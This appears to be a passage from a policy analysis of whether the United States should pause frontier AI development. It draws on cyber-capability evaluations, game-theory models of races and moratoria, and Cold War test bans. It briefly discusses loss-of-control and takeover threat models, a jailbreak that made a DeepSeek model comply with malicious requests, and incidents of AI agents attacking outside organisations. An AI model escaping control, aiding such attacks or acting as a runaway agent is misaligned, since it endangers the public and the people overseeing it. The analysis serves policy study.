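In the good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is widening. When an American company releases a model as big an advance as Anthropic's Mythos Preview was in April 2026, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to secure their computer networks and agree on rules for AI. Their lead attracts allies, customers and researchers, who help to extend it.

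In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster than America does. Chinese military hackers get into more of the world's critical infrastructure, and cheap Chinese models win customers in poorer countries.

So China is still second in the bad scenario, by a gap similar to today's, but it gains an advantage by using its models better. Anthropic thinks countries compete on how capable their models are, how widely they use them at home and sell them abroad, and how politically stable they remain. It considers capability the most important, but says China could make up for weaker models by doing better at adoption and sales.

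During a pause, American companies and government agencies could keep adopting existing models and selling them abroad, and a rule that sent all compute to customers would help them. The paper is therefore weaker evidence against a short pause than it first appears. Anthropic also doesn't estimate how likely either scenario is.

### What a few months are worth in cyberattacks

Anthropic's most concrete example of a military advantage is its own model, Mythos Preview, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built it first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

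The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how quickly this ability is growing. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of cyber tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. At that rate, when the leader's models can handle tasks that take a human expert an hour, a country four months behind can handle tasks of about 33 minutes, and a country seven months behind can handle tasks of about 21 minutes. (This arithmetic is an application of AISI's estimate.)

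That may matter more than it sounds, because progress also comes in jumps. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

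Chinese models have not fully matched that jump. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months, based on comparing Chinese models with American ones released before the jump. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as American models from February 2026, and got about as far in the 32-step attack as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI warned that these results did not show whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview.

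Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, partly show what being second would mean. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint testing by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One test used 41 known weaknesses in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76%, while Kimi K3 scored 32%. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the strongest comparison models completed the hardest step, making the engine run any code the attacker chooses, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none.

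Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found much the same pattern in a separate test. Kimi K3 sustained long attacks better than earlier open models, but it had no verified successes on the hardest set of problems. On the most difficult attacks, a model a few months behind can fail every time while the leading model succeeds about half the time.

AISI describes this gap as preparation time, in which defenders with the best models can repair weaknesses before others can exploit them. During a pause, Americans could go on making repairs with their existing models. The greater danger would begin when Chinese models started to find weaknesses that the American ones missed. Even a few months of that could do lasting harm, because hackers hidden in a power grid or a military network might still be there after the United States regained the lead.

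The tests cannot show how much harm the models could do, because the simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests also leave out any better models that Chinese labs keep private.

The value of a lead in other kinds of warfare is harder to estimate. Anthropic expects that a government could field a new AI capability in weeks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier technologies, such as electricity, which suggests that a lead in AI would not quickly lead to military dominance. On this view, armies still need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to build. Both could be right, because a military can update the software that steers its drones in weeks but cannot double the number of drones that fast. A lead of a few months probably matters most for attacks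 that need only software.

### Repression in China and abroad

Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish other people, which limits their power. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities on a scale that human officers alone could not manage. China has also exported such tools to other authoritarian governments.

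This is a serious harm, but much of it does not depend on who leads. The Chinese government can use whatever models its own companies build, and it does not need the best model to read everybody's messages. An American pause would not speed up the development of Chinese models unless it also gave China more chips or money. It might even slow it, since Chinese labs would have no new American models to copy. Most of the repression inside China would therefore happen with or without a pause, and should not count against one.

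A Chinese lead would make more difference abroad. It could give China more influence over which systems other governments buy and which rules they adopt, and more power to coerce democracies. In Anthropic's own bad scenario, though, Chinese companies win customers with slightly worse but much cheaper models. The United States could compete for those customers during a pause by cutting prices.

### Whether a Chinese lead would last

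Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. But it also argues that a lead in compute compounds, because it leads to better methods and models, which help build the next ones.

If so, the United States would have a good chance of recovering from a pause, as it does in Gan's example of a 36-month halt. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, and American labs could then learn from Chinese work. A Chinese lead would be more likely to last after a freeze on American data centres or large sales of chips to China.

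It could also last if China gained what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to take over the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being slightly ahead would be enough. If AI systems were numbered by capability, they suggest, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but might not dominate one at level 29. To win outright, a leader would have to open a large gap and keep its rival from closing it by theft or sabotage. AI companies' security generally reaches only the second or third level on a five-level scale, where the fifth means they can resist the best-resourced governments.

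AI that rapidly improved itself could still open up a large gap between countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and that if this happened, no country would have the advantage. Their argument is a reason to think permanent Chinese rule is less likely, but only because humans might lose control of AI instead.

Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to permanent dominance. A paused America would still have its submarines and missiles, so China could not simply conquer it unless AI made those weapons useless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect them even against superintelligence. Rendall and his colleagues are less confident, and compare people speculating about this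 to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If Fearon is right, a Chinese lead could still do great harm, but the United States would probably survive as an independent country.

### Why winning could be dangerous too

Some researchers accept, at least for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive, and argue that this makes racing for it dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to improve so fast that rivals could not keep up or intervene, and the technology would have to defeat nuclear deterrents.

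If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain this advantage, they would expect to lose their security for good. They might then decide that it was safer to attack American data centres and chip factories than to wait. They could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk:

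- China does not understand what superintelligence could do, in which case there is no need to race.
- The United States keeps its project secret, which would be very hard for something so large.
- China thinks it can still win, in which case the American lead is too small to allow much caution.

Anthropic expects the opposite, that an overwhelming American lead would deter aggression. Each prediction fits a different kind of lead. China's leaders could live with American superiority, and would have good reason not to start a war, as long as their nuclear weapons still worked. They would have much less to lose by attacking first if they expected those weapons to become useless.

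Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop the project, and it is hard to imagine a country starting a war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. An attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, or during a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Governments also can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win.

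A one-sided pause would remove this reason to attack the United States for as long as it lasted. But if China then came close to a decisive advantage, the United States would have the same reason to attack China. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a system of deterrence based on this incentive, in which each country would sabotage any rival project that came too close to superintelligence. During a pause, the United States could use such threats to prevent a lasting Chinese lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain some time, but worry that better protection against hackers could leave missile strikes as the only option. Progress in chips and algorithms would also eventually let countries do without the huge data centres that make good targets.

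Winning could also be dangerous inside the United States. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled a superintelligent system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely to succeed, especially after a secret and hurried race with little public oversight. Under the weighing rule, an American lead is assumed to be harmless. If an American lead has expected harm w, on the same scale as v, then the loss from being second is v − w rather than v. People who trust American institutions will think w is close to zero, but the harm of a Chinese lead still has to be compared with that of a realistic American lead.

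A race could also make loss of control more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that the sudden jump in capability that makes AI decisive also leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if a country develops AI twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study safety using the systems at each level of capability. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping when a model fails them.

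These arguments do not all need superintelligence to be near or decisive.

| Claim | Does AI have to be decisive? | Does superintelligence have to be near? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese lead brings stronger cyberattacks | No | No |
| A Chinese lead helps authoritarian governments | No | No |
| A short pause leads to permanent Chinese dominance | Yes, or the lead has to compound quickly | Yes |
| A country about to win invites attack | Its rival has to believe so | Its rival has to believe so |
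| Winning leads to dictatorship at home | Yes, in its strongest form | No |
| Racing makes loss of control more likely | No, but a sudden jump would make it worse | No, but there is less time to prepare if it is |

Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, can dismiss the worst fears about both winning and losing the AI race. But anyone who thinks superintelligence would let China dominate the world cannot consistently expect China to calmly let America build it first.

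### If China will not stop

None of the three papers recommends that the United States stop alone. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which both countries would rather hold back together than race, but each should race if the other does, which is an argument for an agreement with inspections. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety both on its own and with others, and to share what it learns, as it shared with the Soviet Union technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

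Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their argument with scores for each outcome, and warn that only the order of the scores matters. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A country therefore does better by racing if its rival races, and no worse if its rival doesn't. The case for restraint depends on restraint making the rival less likely to race. If the scores are taken literally, American restraint would have to cut the chance of China racing by more than a third to be the better choice.

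The paper does not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. A footnote suggests that risks such as human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's decisive advantage. If so, racing each other could be worse for a country than coming second, which would reverse their scores of 1 and 0. The paper also defines racing as putting speed first, so a country that refuses to race could still build AI carefully, while a pause would go further than that.

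Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why governments might race even if they know it is dangerous. Two rivals choose when to deploy a technology that could ruin them both. When each compares going first with letting the other go first, the harm from ruin is the same either way, so only the prize matters. They may deploy even when the expected value is negative, in what Tan calls the "suicide region". Making ruin more harmful enlarges this region, and Tan expects smaller disasters to do little to deter them. Sharing the prize would help, as would making developers liable for unsafe deployment.

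An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the same idea to argue that Washington and Beijing will race because they see certain defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. Tan's reasoning requires only that going second offers no protection from the catastrophe, even if no one believes defeat would be worse.

If that is true, an American pause leaves R in the weighing rule unchanged and is worse than no pause for any v above zero. But this reasoning fails if pausing lowers the total risk.

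### Ranking the two harms

Losing control of a Chinese AI system would be as bad as losing control of an American one, but the two may not be equally likely. Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. By its count, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American officials used a common trick to get around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But these figures are mainly about misuse by people and are weaker evidence about loss of control. The best-known cases of AI systems attacking outside organisations in 2026 involved American companies.

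Katzke and Futerman imagine a government choosing between two dangers. If the United States builds superintelligence now, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. A government that thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as human extinction will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. They contrast this with the view of Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

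Most people are probably somewhere between these positions. Suppose that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and would otherwise get ahead. If c is the chance that China builds the system, holding back has an expected loss of

c × (0.1 + 0.9v)

compared with 0.1 for building it. The table shows how low v has to be for holding back to be better. The last column supposes that Chinese developers have a 20% chance of losing control. (The formula and the table extend the example and do not appear in the paper.)

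| Chance that China builds it | Hold back if v is below (equal care) | Hold back if v is below (less careful China) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.11 | Never |
| 80% | 0.03 | Never |
| 100% | Never | Never |

The United States should hold back if China is unlikely to build superintelligence, even if Chinese dominance would be nearly half as bad as extinction. But holding back permanently achieves nothing if China is certain to build it as carefully as the United States would. In that case, a temporary pause could be worthwhile only if the extra time reduced the chance of losing control.

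The value of v also depends on how long a Chinese lead would last. Suppose that permanent Chinese dominance would be half as bad as a catastrophe, and that a lead of a year or two would be only 2% as bad. If p is the chance that the lead becomes permanent, then

v = 0.5p + 0.02(1 − p)

The invented people with the house-fire and arms-race views had values of 0.1 and 0.3 for v. They could agree on how bad a temporary lead and a permanent one would be, and differ only because the first thinks a lead has about a 17% chance of becoming permanent and the second thinks the chance is 58%. Much of the apparent disagreement about the Chinese government may be about whether the United States could catch up again.

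Anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would be worse than a risk of losing control has to believe that the lead would probably last, that China would use it to dominate other countries, and that China's AI systems would stay obedient. Rendall and colleagues consider the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, given how well superintelligence could manipulate and coerce people.

Loss of control is a worse risk than a Chinese lead if it is fairly likely and people could recover from most such leads. Governments change and rivals catch up, but extinction is permanent. This is a strong reason to accept a brief Chinese lead in return for a large reduction in risk, but a much weaker one if the lead would begin just as AI becomes able to improve itself, because the United States might not have time to restart development.

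## How China and others would respond

Any lead China gained during an American pause would do less harm if China also slowed down, and more if it used the pause to pull ahead. Most estimates of catch-up time and total risk assume that Chinese labs would carry on as before. Nobody can test that assumption directly, because no country at the frontier of AI has ever stopped. The next best evidence is what Chinese companies and officials seem to want from AI, and how rivals behaved when one country gave up a dangerous technology on its own.

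### Whether China is racing at all

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do any mental work a person can. In *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (Brookings, 2026), he explains that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, schools, hospitals, drug research and government offices, much as they once wanted computers and the internet everywhere. American labs compete to build AGI first. Some Chinese founders also talk about AGI, but Chan doesn't think it is their main goal.

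On this account, China would probably carry on much as before during an American pause. A government that wants AI in factories and hospitals can use models that are a few months old, so the pause would give it no reason to stop and no special reason to hurry.

R. David Edelman, who ran cyber diplomacy for the Obama administration, agreed with Chan that "race" is an oversimplification. But he thinks China has a real economic and political need to race, whereas American politicians more often use the word to justify policies they already want. Some Chinese companies also have larger ambitions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence. ByteDance's ban on distillation suggests that the company wants to lead too.

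China's chip purchases don't clearly show whether it is racing to build superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they may buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A country in such a race would presumably buy all the chips it could get. But Bessent attributed the low orders to China building its own chip industry, and Chinese labs have gone to great lengths to rent or smuggle better chips than the H200.

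In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can create one. Each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, which then invests more and confirms the first country's fears. They also think a leader's speed helps its rivals, who learn what works from each breakthrough. By this reasoning, China would slow down if America paused, because it would feel less threatened and have fewer American breakthroughs to learn from.

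The evidence on drafting gives decent support to the claim about guidance. The claim about threats is more speculative, since Arbel and Tokson don't show that Chinese spending rises and falls with American spending. China clearly reacted to American pressure when it put money into its own chip industry after Washington tightened export controls, but we can't infer from this how it would react to American restraint. If the leader stopped, a company content to follow might become more ambitious, and investors might fund it.

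### How Beijing read the slowdown talk

Chinese state media treated the American debate of September 2026 as a manoeuvre against China. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the Global Times that leading companies always want everyone else to slow down once their lead becomes harder to keep. He predicted that none of them would slow down. The newspaper also quoted Li Yong, a trade researcher, who called the safety argument a cover for companies whose enormous investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

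The official response was milder. On 14 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper efforts to govern AI. He did not welcome a slowdown or offer one. Ten days later Xi Jinping visited the White House and, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), urged safeguards on AI while President Trump resisted curbs.

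This is weak evidence of what China would do, because a telecoms analyst and a trade researcher don't set Chinese AI policy, and the Global Times would probably have published something hostile whatever Amodei had written. But Ma's prediction can at least be tested. If American companies really stopped, under a law that Chinese analysts could read, it would be hard to keep calling the slowdown a trick.

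If the pause came with the tighter chip controls and action against distillation that Amodei also wants, those measures would buy the United States time, but they would support the Chinese reading that Americans want China to fall behind. An American government would have to choose how much goodwill to give up for a longer safe pause.

### What the dialogue has produced

Trump and Xi agreed to hold new AI safety talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The first took place in the United States in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides.

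During Xi's state visit later that month, the governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while the Chinese foreign ministry called them the China-US AI Dialogue.

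The channel could matter a lot if something like OpenAI's July incident spread between the US and China. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche's point that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that a runaway AI agent in its networks was not a deliberate attack. The investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would answer the call.

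Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

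The most specific result is an understanding that a human must always take part in launching a major military operation. Bessent announced it on television after the summit. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither side's written statements mention it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check it. The understanding resembles Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement about human control over nuclear weapons.

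Nothing in these agreements would slow AI development in either country. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any global rules that would stifle the technology, and Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The talks could still modestly help a paused United States. Former American officials say the talks give Washington a view of China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The government would need that information to judge how long it had before China caught up.

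### When self-interest favours a moratorium

China might stop without a treaty if its leaders thought that racing was bad for China. Edward Roussel and his colleagues work out when this would be true in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026 that has not gone through peer review. Each of two countries chooses to race, with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or to pause, which makes a win safe but less likely. A safe win is worth 1. Three quantities do most of the work:

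- W is the winner's advantage. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 a safe win by either country benefits both equally.
- C is the cost of losing control, compared with the value of a safe win. It can be larger than 1.
- σ is uncertainty. Roussel and his colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas it works like luck, because a higher σ makes a capability lead less decisive.

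Let P be the leader's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, let s be the 85% chance that a racing winner avoids disaster, and let B be (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much racing helps. The leader should pause even though the follower races if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

The follower should join a leader that has already paused if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))P/(1 − s) − 1

The table works these out for a few cases. (The preprint gives the formulas and plots them, but the figures here are an application of them.)

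| Case | Leader pauses alone if C is at least | Follower joins if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.35 | 3.56 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, W = 0.7 | 0.65 | 2.19 |
| More uncertainty, σ = 0.2 | 0.70 | 1.57 |
| No lead, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 8.86 | 1.59 |

In the top row, if both countries put C at 2, the leader pauses out of self-interest and the follower exploits the pause by racing on. Roussel and his colleagues call this Subversion. If both put C at 4, the follower pauses too. Whether an American pause would lead China to pause too therefore depends on how bad Chinese leaders think losing control would be. They need to fear it more than the Americans do, because a follower that also pauses will probably lose.

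When neither country has a lead, each is willing to stop if the other does, but not while the other races. This case is called Trust, and it holds over a wide range of C, from 1.59 to 8.86. In it, an American pause that China could see and believe would be enough to make stopping China's best choice. But the United States would have to stop first, and if China didn't follow, the United States would have done better by racing.

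The model makes a lone pause look better than it would be in reality. In the top row, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both race and 62% if it pauses alone, because the model treats a pause as a fixed handicap rather than a halt whose disadvantage grows every month. The model also ends when one country builds superintelligence, so it leaves out the possibility that the loser later causes a disaster of its own.

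Roussel and his colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order and the safety institutes that followed the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Most of this evidence is from the United States and Europe, and President Trump cancelled the Biden order in his first days back in office. The evidence from China is Xi's repeated line about human control and the country's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, neither of which required China to give up much. Two of Roussel's co-authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

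### The temptation to cheat

If self-interest isn't enough to make both countries pause, they need an agreement, and each has to be able to catch the other breaking it. Gan models this as a game with made-up values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the future is worth another 4, which they split unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

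| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each does better by advancing no matter what the other does. A one-sided pause halves the chance of catastrophe, from 40% to 20%, but the paused country is still worse off than in a race because it gives up its share of control. Its payoff is 0.6 instead of 1.0, while the two countries' combined payoff rises from 2.0 to 3.8. So on these numbers, whether a one-sided pause is better than no pause depends on whose interests are counted, the paused country's or both countries'.

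Suppose both countries agree to pause and one of them considers cheating. It gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the other country finds out in time and restarts. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. This threshold is low, but at that detection rate a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

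Growing compute makes cooperation harder to justify, because it shortens the warning time before a cheating follower catches up, and faster detection costs more. In Gan's main example, the cost of monitoring cancels out the whole benefit of cooperation after 18.9 months, when the warning time has fallen to just under seven months.

| Change to the example | How long an agreement can last |
|---|---|
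| None | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 months |
| Both do the same safety research, and can prove it | 25.5 months |
| Follower gets 61% of its progress from drafting, not 81% | 8.0 months |
| Follower gets 41% of its progress from drafting | 2.5 months |

As with catch-up time, the last two rows are probably the most realistic, so the main example is too optimistic about how long an agreement would last. Cheaper monitoring would help, and so would capping both countries' chips, which would slow the growth that shortens the warning time.

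Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, doubts that monitoring could work at all. He writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that inspectors can examine a uranium centrifuge but not a model, because AI depends on data, algorithms and talent scattered around the world. He overstates the problem for frontier training, which needs huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity in places that inspectors could visit. But he is right that inspectors couldn't find a new algorithm by counting chips. Inspections may also reveal secrets to a rival, a risk that Gan leaves out.

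Gan's agreement also depends on a credible threat to restart. With the chosen values, the threat is credible because a country that catches its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting. It is much less credible if a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's takeoff model. Governments that fear a race this much are the most likely to pause, but their threats to restart are the hardest to believe because their rivals know they would rather lose than race. In that version, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can last only until month 10.4.

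### Good faith and leverage

If the United States stops before any agreement exists, China has less to gain from making one. In Gan's game, if the United States will race until China agrees to stop, China gets 2.5 from agreeing and 1.0 from refusing, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. If the United States has already stopped and will stay stopped, China gets 2.5 from joining and 3.2 from carrying on. The United States would already have made the concession that it might have traded for China's agreement to stop.

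This calculation assumes that each government knows what the other wants. The Chinese experts in the Global Times don't think American talk about safety is sincere, and a government that agreed with them would suspect any treaty the Americans proposed. Stopping is more convincing than talking because a country that only wanted to dominate would lose too much by doing it. The psychologist Charles Osgood built a strategy on this idea in 1962, during the Cold War. He proposed that one side announce a small concession, carry it out whether or not the other side responded, and offer a larger one only after the rival had made a concession of its own.

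A pause could make a treaty more likely if the main obstacle is mistrust, and less likely if it is China's desire for the lead. Both obstacles probably exist to some extent. The United States could keep more leverage by setting an end date and promising to extend the pause only if China joined. That would give China a reason to join, provided American companies could restart quickly and China believed they would.

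A paused United States could also offer to relax its chip controls. These were Beijing's most urgent complaint in November 2026, and China might well concede a lot in return. But relaxing them would weaken any later agreement, because more chips would make it easier for China to cheat and would shorten the warning time.

### When countries have stopped alone

The best example of one-sided restraint leading to a treaty is President Nixon's decision on 25 November 1969 to renounce biological weapons and destroy American stocks. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it accepted a separate biological ban. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

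The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, is also the best example of cheating. Within about two years of signing it, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that became the core of the largest biological weapons programme in history. Anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin, as Russian president, admitted the truth in 1992. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement, although the United States had in fact given up its biological weapons.

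AI research, like biology, can serve both peaceful and dangerous ends, so a secret programme can hide behind a legitimate one. Frontier AI is easier to find than a germ laboratory because it needs enormous data centres. The larger difference is that an American president who paused AI would be giving up a technology that many officials consider decisive. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear missiles, so the Soviet programme never threatened to overtake America in anything that decided the balance of power.

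The Soviet Union tried a one-sided pause on nuclear tests. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped them on 6 August 1985, invited the United States to join him, and extended the halt several times. The Reagan administration refused, saying that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, and that it could not verify a ban. The United States conducted more than 20 tests during the pause, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987.

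The Soviet pause in nuclear testing failed to make the United States stop, but it had some effect on American politics. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests, though it dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit that October. The pause also helped with verification. American scientists set up seismometers near the Soviet test site in the summer of 1986, and two years later each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site.

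An American AI pause could easily go the same way, with China welcoming it and continuing its own work. The Soviet Union risked little because it already had thousands of working warheads, and 18 months without tests hardly affected them. An AI pause that long would use up the whole American lead on almost any estimate. China also has no elected legislature that could force its government to respond, so a pause would probably create less domestic political pressure there.

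The moratoria of the early 1990s worked much better. Gorbachev announced another halt to Soviet tests in October 1991, which Russia continued after the Soviet Union broke up, and France stopped testing in April 1992. In October 1992 President Bush reluctantly signed a law that halted American tests for nine months, allowed a small number afterwards, and banned them after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the halt, which also kept Britain from testing because it relied on the American site in Nevada. Formal talks on a complete ban began in January 1994, and the five recognised nuclear powers signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has not entered into force.

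China tested nuclear weapons seven times between October 1993 and July 1996, while the United States, Russia and Britain held back, and then signed the test ban treaty. France also resumed testing and carried out six tests before it signed. As one would expect of a follower, China used the others' restraint to finish the work it wanted to do before joining them. This did the Americans little harm, since they had carried out more than a thousand tests and China about 45. The same behaviour would harm them far more in AI, where the lead is a matter of months.

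The other conditions for a pause on nuclear testing were also unusually good. The Cold War had ended, nuclear weapons were a mature technology, and seismologists could detect most explosions from far away. None of this holds for AI, but the American law of 1992 is still a useful model because it stopped testing, set a date, and specified what would make the United States start again.

### Other countries and open models

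Other countries would react mainly as customers of American AI companies. Edelman says European governments already worry about depending on these companies, because Washington could order them to cut Europe off. Amir's account of a June 2026 order gives them reason to worry. He writes that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and that the company could comply only by switching them off for everybody. A pause would leave existing models running, but it might still convince some governments that they need their own.

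Few middle powers could build a frontier model soon, so they would be more useful in diplomacy. Amir thinks countries such as Australia could draft rules that neither Washington nor Beijing would want to accept from the other, and could start with rules that benefit a country even if its rival ignores them, such as keeping humans in charge of lethal force. These rules would not make anyone pause, but they might give the two governments some practice at keeping promises to each other.

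Open-weight models are harder to deal with because no government can recall one once people have downloaded it, and developers anywhere can keep improving it. Most of the strongest are Chinese. Edelman says that some companies use them despite security worries because they cost about a twentieth as much as American ones. During an American pause, the best open models would keep improving while the best American ones did not, and more developers would switch. If Chinese labs then passed the last American model and published the weights, anyone with enough chips could build on the most advanced models, including people in countries that had never been in the race.
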